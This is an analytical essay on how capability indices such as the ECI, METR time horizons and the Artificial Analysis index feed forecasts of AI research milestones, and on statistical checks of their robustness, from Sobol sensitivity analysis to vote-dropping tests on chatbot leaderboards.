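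The two shorter doubling times show how an outlier in an index can affect a forecast. In surveys seven months apart, Anthropic's employees estimated their coding uplift at 1.25 and then at 4. The uplift minus one grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the second estimate came after Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-term AECI trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* corrects for this by using the date on which the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's score. The model was about five months ahead of the trend, so the correction lengthens the interval from seven months to twelve and the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

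Without the correction, one model's 5.8 surplus points would have moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder about six months earlier. The correction would be a mistake if Mythos Preview was the start of a real acceleration, because it would remove part of the signal. In August it was hard to judge whether the acceleration was real. Kokotajlo chose five months, deferring partly to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

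The revenue method uses the ECI directly. So far, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they expect when the first Automated Coder arrives. If a perfect score on one benchmark raised the leading model's ECI by 2.6 points, as in the earlier ten-benchmark example, the predicted revenue would rise by about 50%. With the index rising by 15 points a year, the forecast date would be two months earlier.

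Revenue also depends on more than capability. The forecasters mention profit margins and the share of computing power that goes to customers, and they expect growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog added that trial projects and supplier-financed deals can raise revenue without any gain in capability, and that competition can hold revenue down even as capability rises.

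Each forecaster chooses how to weight the three methods. According to one reader, uplift had about half the weight in Kokotajlo's forecast. The uplift method alone gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. That range of four and a half years is much wider than any shift a single benchmark error would cause.

Kokotajlo took some confidence from all three methods giving nearly the same date, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because he guessed the inputs to all of them. The group admits that it may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed its views. The methods also share a projection of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), so an error in it would shift all three dates in the same direction. The group's model converts the projection into ECI points by setting the present level at 161 and the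 present growth rate at 15 points a year.

### The November revision

The group's forecasts changed much more in November. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the biggest single influence was METR's report on Anthropic, rather than a new METR suite or a new public model. The group now forecasts the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development.

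The forecasters concluded from METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up and AI's share in it that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

METR's range for the total speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would account for a factor of 1.24 at the low end and 2.6 at the high end. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The low end of METR's range would have matched his prediction and given him no reason to revise it.

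Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the estimate into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the software uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
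| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

The forecasters get their earliest date by running their model many times with different assumptions and discarding the runs that don't match METR's estimate. Very few runs reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, so the remaining runs tend to have unusually aggressive assumptions. If the true figure is lower, the filter has kept the wrong runs. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than most of the remaining runs had.

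The latest date relies on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Infobae reports that METR considers Anthropic's informal staff polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

The uncertainty in METR's main estimate can shift a forecast by almost a year, even before the forecaster allows for further acceleration. Suppose that a milestone is 40 AECI points away and that the old rate was 13.6 points a year. Reaching it would take 35 months at the old rate and 19 months at 1.9 times that rate, METR's main estimate. At the ends of METR's 95% interval, 1.5 and 2.8 times the old rate, it would take 24 and 13 months.

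In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on the AECI graph. He agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Because small differences in acceleration can change the dates greatly, he recommends plans that would work whether or not such a researcher arrives that year.

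The redactions make the revision harder to assess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that METR's report was "missing too much". It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wants much more concrete evidence. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

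### Predicting hours from points

Forecasters also use one index to predict another, especially when a new model has benchmark scores but no time horizon yet. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by Alexander Barry, used the AECI to predict horizons for two Claude models:

| Model | Predicted 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
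| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

METR later measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on an early version of Mythos Preview. Barry's prediction was 1.8 times as long. If the horizon doubles every four months, the error is just over three months, or about four ECI points at five points per doubling. Some of the difference may reflect changes between that version and the final model, which METR did not test.

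The prediction for the 50% horizon is harder to test. It lies inside METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but almost any reasonable guess would too. Barry had warned that TH1.1 probably couldn't measure such a long horizon accurately.

In Barry's formula, the AECI explained more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of earlier models' 50% horizons. But any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will fit each other well, and a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the forecast the further a forecaster extends the line. Barry's two 50% predictions imply roughly one doubling for every four AECI points, while the usual rule of thumb for 80% horizons is one doubling for every five ECI points. For a model 30 points further on, the two rules give horizons that differ by a factor of about 2.5.

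Another forecaster's attempt in February 2026 shows how much a single model can change such a conversion. He added four benchmarks to the ECI and used the result to predict horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Opus came out far ahead, largely because of its score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also did very well on that benchmark. In the refitted index, ARC-AGI-2 counted as easier and another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as harder. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model had new results, and Gemini ranked first with a predicted horizon of 11 hours.

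Before the Gemini results arrived, the forecaster already distrusted METR's high published estimate of 12 hours for Opus and guessed 8.7 hours instead. Barry's later checks gave figures between about 5 and 12 hours, so it is still unclear whether the forecaster was right to discount the outlier.

### Forecasts written in index points

A forecast written in index points can fail because the index changes. Suppose forecasters had been asked in August 2026 whether any model would score 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 had a score of 63 at the time. A month later, the same model scored 51 on a new version of the index, so reaching 65 had become much harder without any change in AI.

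The question writer can avoid this by naming a version of the index, provided its maker keeps scoring new models on that version. The writer can also ask about a lead over a named model, measured on whichever version is current. This works better for the ECI, which keeps its two anchor models at fixed values, than for an index whose tests change in difficulty.

The AI Futures Project instead re-estimates its inputs when METR changes its suite. This keeps the forecast up to date, but readers then need to know how much of any revision came from the change of suite. A forecast of a real-world milestone doesn't use index points, though people can still disagree about whether the milestone has arrived. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence was February 2033 in early September 2026, according to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

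### Why many errors barely matter

METR's defenders point out that horizons have doubled so many times that a twofold error is small by comparison. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler supports this, since the doubling time barely changed. With four-month doublings, even the possible shift in horizons by a factor of 2.3 equals just under five months of progress. Other analysts have replaced METR's logistic curve with a straight line or local averages and still found an exponential trend, though with wider intervals.

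Even a tenfold disagreement about horizons may have only a modest effect on forecast dates. An 80% horizon can describe a task of average difficulty for its length or a task chosen at random from all those of that length. The second definition gives much shorter horizons, because some tasks are far harder than others that take people just as long. In one analysis, the two horizons differed about tenfold, but the forecast date for a very distant threshold moved only from June 2030 to April 2031.

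An error in the time estimates for tasks distorts the doubling time if the error changes with task length. Suppose that METR's estimates are right for one-hour tasks but double the true values for 100-hour tasks. As the measured horizon grows from one hour to 100 hours, the true horizon grows from one hour to only 50. That is 5.6 doublings instead of 6.6, so a measured doubling time of four months should be about 4.7 months.

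Doublings may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models with a flexible curve linking the time tasks take humans to their difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Lengthening a horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

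Leading models passed through most of that flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, so a trend that includes those years may overstate how quickly they will advance through longer task lengths. The 3.6-month doubling time from METR's new suite is some evidence against a large slowdown so far.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A forecast that METR's horizon will reach 2,000 hours can still be right or wrong, but a steady doubling time is not enough to show that general capability is growing steadily.

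### When different curves fit the same past

METR's data also don't show which curve to extend. One reanalysis fitted four curves to the TH1.1 results, with GPT-5.2 as the newest model. One curve had a constant doubling time, two accelerated, and one levelled off. They fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Thomas Kwa of METR suspected that the results back to 2019 would favour a constant doubling time or slight acceleration, but the curves still fitted almost equally well when the older models were included.

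Suppose horizons doubled six times over the past two years. Each doubling may have taken four months, or each may have taken 10% less or 10% more time than the one before. All three histories start and end at the same points, and the two with changing doubling times stay within a factor of about 1.4 of the constant one. METR's error bars for a single model have usually been wider than that.

| Pattern | Next doubling | Next seven doublings |
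|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 2.7 months | 14 months |
| Constant doubling time | 4 months | 28 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 5.5 months | 52 months |

The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 27 months, just before the constant-doubling curve completes its seventh doubling. Removing one model or correcting one score won't show which curve is right, so forecasters have to rely on other evidence, such as how fast computing budgets can grow and how much AI is helping with research. The two curves will still be close together over the next few months, so short-term forecasts depend much less on which one is used.

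### Test hours and working hours

A forecast can also extend the right curve and still be wrong about ordinary work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares horizons predicted from the ECI with company records of what AI agents achieve. He finds that agents can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for tool errors and tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

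The predicted horizons are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam also finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. Some gap was expected, because METR knew that specialists could finish many of its tasks much faster than its own workers, perhaps up to ten times as fast, and *AI 2027* had warned that test times differ from real ones.

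Even these gaps are small on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace, and Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close the gap. His more serious claim is that the gap is growing. If test horizons double every four months and working horizons every eight, the gap doubles every eight months. Seven doublings of the working horizon would then take 56 months instead of 28.

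The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is growing, because the tasks in OpenAI's records may have become harder over time. METR gives every model the same tasks, so its suite is better for measuring growth. Naam's figures are a better guide to how much work a company can hand over today without checking it.

Coding uplift avoids part of this problem because it concerns engineers' actual work. An agent that is reliable only on 16-minute tasks can still save much time if an engineer plans the project and checks each step. But uplift estimates come largely from employees' impressions, so a forecaster who switches from horizons to uplift gives up a repeatable test for a more relevant but less reliable measure.

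## Which robustness checks exist, and what does each one detect?

Most robustness checks change either the choices behind an index, such as its weights, or the data, for instance by removing a model. These checks can show that a conclusion is fragile, but not that the tests in the index cover the right kinds of work.

### Varying every choice at once

Statisticians developed the checks on methodological choices for indices that rank countries. A review had counted more than 160 such indices by 2006, according to the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook recommends uncertainty analysis, which Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola had applied to composite indices in a 2005 paper. The analyst makes all the choices at random, recalculates the index, and repeats this many times. Each country then has a range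 of ranks instead of a single one.

The handbook's worked example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, such as patents, internet use and years of schooling. In each run, a computer chose at random which indicator to drop, if any. It also chose at random from three ways to put the indicators on a common scale, three ways to combine them and three weighting schemes. Two of the schemes used the weights of one expert, picked at random from 20.

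On average, the 23 countries moved almost three places from their original ranks across the runs, and about nine places in the most extreme runs. The handbook concludes that if these options reflect real disagreement among experts, the index is not a robust measure of technology achievement.

The choice of mean can change a country's rank substantially. With equal weights, South Korea ranked fifth by the arithmetic mean and 16th by the geometric mean. Its values for royalties and internet use were far lower than those of the other leading countries, and low values reduce the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean.

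Countries near the top and bottom moved least. On AI leaderboards, by contrast, most reshuffling often happens at the top, probably because the leading models are so close together.

Uncertainty analysis mainly tests the index value. It can also test a trend if the analyst records the slope ratio in each run and also varies the breakpoint and the rule for choosing models. It covers only the options the analyst lists, so if every option uses the same faulty answer key, the ranks may barely change.

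### Which choice matters most?

Sensitivity analysis divides the variation between the choices that caused it. Let Y be the result, such as a model's rank, and let Xᵢ be one of the choices. The OECD handbook uses two measures, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

first-order index = Var(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / Var(Y)

total index = E(Var(Y | all choices except Xᵢ)) / Var(Y)

E means an average and Var means a variance. For the first-order index, the analyst fixes one choice, averages the result over all the others, and sees how much this average varies between the options for that choice. For the total index, the analyst fixes all the other choices and sees how much the result still varies as this one changes, so the index includes interactions, effects that appear only when two or more choices combine.

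In the example from the first section, model A scores 60 on all five benchmarks, and model B scores 52 on four and 99 on the fifth. An analyst can use the arithmetic or geometric mean, and can keep or drop the fifth benchmark. B leads in only one of the four combinations, the arithmetic mean with the fifth benchmark included.

Let Y be 1 if B leads and 0 if A does. Its variance is 3/16. B leads half the time with the arithmetic mean and never with the geometric mean, so Y averages 1/2 and 0 under the two formulas. The variance of those two averages is 1/16, which gives the choice of formula a first-order index of 1/3. Its total index is 2/3, and the fifth benchmark has the same two indices. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the formula and the benchmark.

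In the Technology Achievement Index, interactions mattered even more. This table divides up the variance in the average change of rank:

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling of the indicators | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Dropping an indicator | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Way of combining indicators | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Weighting scheme | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Expert | 0.07 | 0.40 |

The first-order indices sum to 0.5, so half of the variance comes from interactions. The weighting scheme plays a part in a third of the variance, but an analyst who looked only at first-order effects would conclude that it hardly matters. The scaling method does have little effect, so the index maker can pick any of the three methods.

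Barry's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 hint that corrections to an AI index can interact. Using only private tasks cut the model's time horizon by 40%, and correcting for noise in task lengths cut it by 36%. If these effects were independent, applying both corrections would give a horizon of about 4 hours 35 minutes. Barry got 5 hours 20 minutes, so the corrections partly overlap.

The handbook's method for computing Sobol indices needs 4,000 recalculations for six choices and samples of 500. That is easy for a weighted average but slow for the ECI, because each recalculation refits the whole statistical model. An analyst could use the faster least-squares version to find the choices that matter, then check those with the full model.

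### Random weights

A simpler check varies only the weights. B scores 39 points higher than A on the fifth benchmark and eight points lower on the others, so with the arithmetic mean, B leads when the fifth benchmark's weight exceeds 8/47, or about 17%.

If an analyst draws the five weights uniformly from all combinations that add up to 100%, the fifth weight has a (39/47)⁴, or 47%, chance of exceeding this threshold. A randomly weighted index is therefore slightly more likely to rank A first, even though the equal-weights index ranks B first.

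The answer depends on how the analyst draws the weights. If the weights stay closer to equal, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points instead of 16, B leads in 68% of draws. Both figures show how often B leads under a certain range of weights, not the probability that B is the better model, so the analyst should choose a range that people might defend.

A benchmark's weight can also differ greatly from its effect on the ranking. Suppose an index gives each of five tests a weight of 20%, and their scores are equally spread out. Four of the tests have correlations of 0.8 with one another, and the fifth is unrelated to them. Each of the four explains 79% of the variation in the index, while the fifth explains only 7%. The fifth would need a weight of 46% to make all five equally important.

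*Ratings and Rankings* found that in most of the cases it examined, changing the weights couldn't give each indicator the importance that developers claimed for it, because the indicators were too closely correlated. An index maker who gives four categories a weight of 25% each should therefore also report how strongly each category correlates with the total.

### Removing one result or model

In a leave-one-out check, removing questions tests a benchmark score, removing benchmarks tests an index value, and removing models tests a trend and any forecast based on it.

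The check can also test the difficulty scale. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated the difficulty of benchmark questions from the results of 12 AI models, then repeated the calculation 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The lowest correlation was 0.91, so no single model determined which questions counted as hard. But correlation can't detect a shift that makes every question seem harder by the same amount, and such a shift in one benchmark would change models' scores on an index like the ECI.

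Leave-one-out checks can miss two similar outliers, because when one is removed the other still distorts the result. In the earlier series, eight models are released a quarter of a year apart and lie exactly on a line that rises by 13.6 points a year. Suppose that a quarter later, a developer releases two versions of a ninth model, both 5.8 points above the line. The trend rate becomes 15.8 points a year. Removing either version lowers it only to 15.1, and removing any other model changes it by even less. Removing both versions returns it to 13.6. An analyst can avoid this problem by removing related models together, as Barry did with whole families of tasks.

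Cook's distance is a standard measure of how far a whole fitted line moves when one point is removed:

Cook's distance = e² / (p × s²) × h / (1 − h)²

Here e is the point's distance from the line fitted to all the data, and s² is the variance of the scatter around that line. A straight line has two fitted parameters, so p is 2. The leverage h is still 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx, but now calculated with the point included. Analysts often look closely at any point with a value above 1.

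If only one version of the ninth model exists, its Cook's distance is 2.1. If the fifth of the nine models had the same 5.8-point surplus instead, its Cook's distance would be 0.44. That value comes entirely from the line moving up, because a model in the middle of the series doesn't change the slope. An analyst who cares about the trend rate should therefore also report the change in that rate. Like any check that removes one point at a time, Cook's distance handles pairs of outliers poorly.

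### What a bootstrap resamples

A bootstrap tests different results depending on what the analyst resamples. Resampling questions tests a benchmark score, resampling benchmarks tests an index value, and resampling models tests a trend. In each case the analyst treats the resampled units as independent draws from a larger population, and the interval is too narrow if they aren't.

If a suite has 80 tasks in ten families of eight, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is about 2.1 times what an analyst would get by resampling single tasks. METR avoids most of this underestimation by resampling families first. A bootstrap over models also underestimates the standard error when several models come from one developer and share most of their training.

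Repeating a test measures only how much the score varies between runs. Artificial Analysis lists how many times it repeats each evaluation, and these repeats reduce the effect of luck in a single run. If a model answers the same 70 of 100 questions correctly every time, the repeats show no variation, but the standard error from the choice of questions is still about 4.6 percentage points.

A bootstrap over existing tasks also can't reveal missing kinds of task. METR's old suite has no tasks that require cooperation with other people, so no resample of it will include one.

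### Limiting the pull of outliers

An analyst can also refit an index with a method that limits the influence of surprising results. If the index changes a lot, a few results probably had a large effect on the original.

Two such methods treat extreme results differently. A Huber estimate treats small deviations as an ordinary average does but caps the influence of large ones. A fit based on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution reduces the influence of very distant results almost to zero. In the table, nine benchmarks imply that a model's capability is 150, and the tenth implies a higher value. The Huber cap is 2.7 points, and the Cauchy scale is 2.

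| Capability implied by the tenth benchmark | Mean | Huber | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.11 |
| 155 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.08 |
| 165 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.03 |

If the 165 came from a faulty answer key, the Cauchy estimate is clearly the best, but if it reflects a real breakthrough, that estimate discards nearly all of the evidence. These methods are therefore useful as a check on an index value or, as with the Theil–Sen line, on a trend.

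### Going back to earlier dates

Walk-forward refitting, which Epoch and Anthropic both used, tests trends and forecasts by repeating the analysis with only the data available at earlier dates. The analyst has to remove later benchmarks as well as later models, and undo later corrections to scores. Otherwise the test uses information that nobody had at the time.

The test is less informative when there are few past releases. If none of eight earlier releases looked like an acceleration, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). A good record also gives little assurance about changes that have never happened before, such as a new training method.

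The result also depends on the type of change the analyst looks for. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method for detecting acceleration assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more gradual. A gradual acceleration might take longer to detect than the two to three months in their simulations.

### The smallest removal that changes the answer

Checking every possible group of data points quickly becomes impractical. Removing four points from 400 can be done in more than a billion ways, which would take over 33 years at one second each. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, offer a shortcut for finding a small group whose removal reverses a conclusion:

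1. Give every data point a weight of 1.
2. Calculate each point's influence score, which is how quickly the estimate changes as its weight changes.
3. Sort the scores and add them up, starting with the points that most support the conclusion, until the total is large enough to reverse it.
4. Remove those points and repeat the original analysis to confirm the reversal.

For a straight trend line, a point's influence score is (x − x̄) × e / Sxx, so the most influential points are far from both the average date and the line.

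The paper's most striking example is a study of small loans that covered about 16,500 households in Mexico. The study estimated that access to loans lowered business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, adjusted for local prices. Removing one household, which had an influence score of 4.95, changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. The original estimate was not statistically significant, so the change of sign is less surprising than it sounds. But removing only 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

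A statistically significant result can still be fragile in this way. In the theory of Broderick and colleagues, removing a fraction α of the data can reverse a result only if its signal-to-noise ratio is at most √(α × (1 − α)), which is about 0.1 for 1% of the data. The ratio is roughly the estimate divided by its standard error, divided again by the square root of the number of data points. An estimate from 10,000 data points that is five times its standard error has a ratio of about 0.05. Removing 100 points might therefore reverse it, even though chance alone would almost never produce such an estimate.

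The shortcut works best when the removed group is a tiny part of the data. In the earlier series with two versions of the ninth model, the two versions' influence scores add up to one point a year, but removing both lowers the rate by 2.2. For such a short series, trying every group is better. A series of ten models has only 175 groups of one, two or three, so a computer can refit the trend with each one removed almost instantly.

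An analyst could apply this check to the claim that Anthropic's progress has sped up by at least 50% by reporting the smallest number of models whose removal would bring the ratio below 1.5. That number would be easier to interpret than a general statement that the ratio was stable.

Finding a small group of influential observations doesn't prove that the data are wrong. Broderick and colleagues recommend keeping such results but being more cautious about applying them to somewhat different populations. Their method can't test data that the analyst never collected.

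### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to chatbot leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of i − score of j)))

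This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with a rival's score in place of a benchmark's difficulty.

Dropping two of the 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview. Dropping three votes was enough to change the top five.

| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes dropped to change the leader | Share of all votes |
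|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it has carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also includes only six models, so a wider gap between the top two could be part of the reason. Basketball rankings were fragile too: dropping 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

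The result reflects how close the top two models are more than it reflects the quality of the votes. If two votes can reverse their order, the models are practically tied, and the site could list them as sharing first place. The site also ranks models by bootstrap intervals, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. On some leaderboards, a model was the sole leader by that method until Huang and colleagues dropped a few votes.

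Huang and colleagues confirmed each reversal by recalculating the scores, so the reversals they report are certain. But the shortcut they use to find reversals can miss fragile rankings, so a leaderboard that passes the check isn't necessarily robust. The check takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes, so sites could run it before each update.

A similar check on the ECI would remove scores instead of votes. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points. One surprising score of 95% raised the result by more than that in the ten-benchmark example, so a single score may have been enough to change the two models' order.

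### Comparing with another index

If two indices use different data and methods but lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion is less likely to depend on the quirks of either index. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built its own capability scale and found a correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models. The scale's correlation with models' ranks in user votes was weaker, with an absolute value of 0.70 across 69 models. Shared benchmark scores and the wide range of old and new models may both have raised the correlation with the ECI.

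The paper also found that its estimates were more precise for stronger models. The typical standard error fell from 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 for the strongest. The paper attributes this to developers and leaderboards testing the strongest models on more benchmarks. Extra results can therefore outweigh the information lost to saturated tests, at least on some scales. Among the leading models on the ECI, however, the intervals get wider as scores rise.

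An index can also be compared with a different kind of measurement. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict METR's time horizons. The scores explained about 75% of the variation in time horizons among models held back for testing, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Some single benchmarks did better than the combined score, but each of these had results for at most 13 of METR's models, so their advantage could be due to luck.

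*One Capability or Many?* (2026) compared the errors of a single index with those of several factors. Its tests of statistical fit and of prediction gave conflicting results for economic benchmarks, so an index maker should report both.

Comparisons between indices need the same models in each index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, examined a trend with three capability scales, but the Artificial Analysis index covered only 55% of the papers. If a trend changes when the analyst switches scales, the cause may be the missing papers rather than the scale itself. The analyst can separate the two effects by recalculating the trend on the papers that every scale covers.

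### Which checks have the index makers published?

Some published checks, such as Epoch AI's intervals, are easier to use than others. When Artificial Analysis changed its graders in August 2026, it said rankings had remained "largely consistent". A rank correlation or a list of the models that changed places would make that claim easier to assess.

The table lists the main checks and, in the last column, the addition that would help readers most.

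| Index | Main published checks | Stages tested | Most useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Credible intervals; trends with models removed; predictions of later models; comparison with three other measures | Index value, trend, forecast | Leading models' scores with each benchmark removed |
| AECI | Refits on random 80% samples of benchmarks; removal of benchmark families and groups of models; walk-forward refitting; METR's alternative analyses | Index value, trend | The slope ratio from every removal and past date |
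| METR's time horizon | Bootstrap over families, tasks and attempts; alternative curves; task families left out; public tasks removed; correction for noise in task lengths; different rules for cheating | Test score, index value | The smallest number of tasks whose removal changes which model leads |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Repeated runs; score changes after a change of graders; some results in a second harness | Test score, index value | Each model's range of ranks under random weights |
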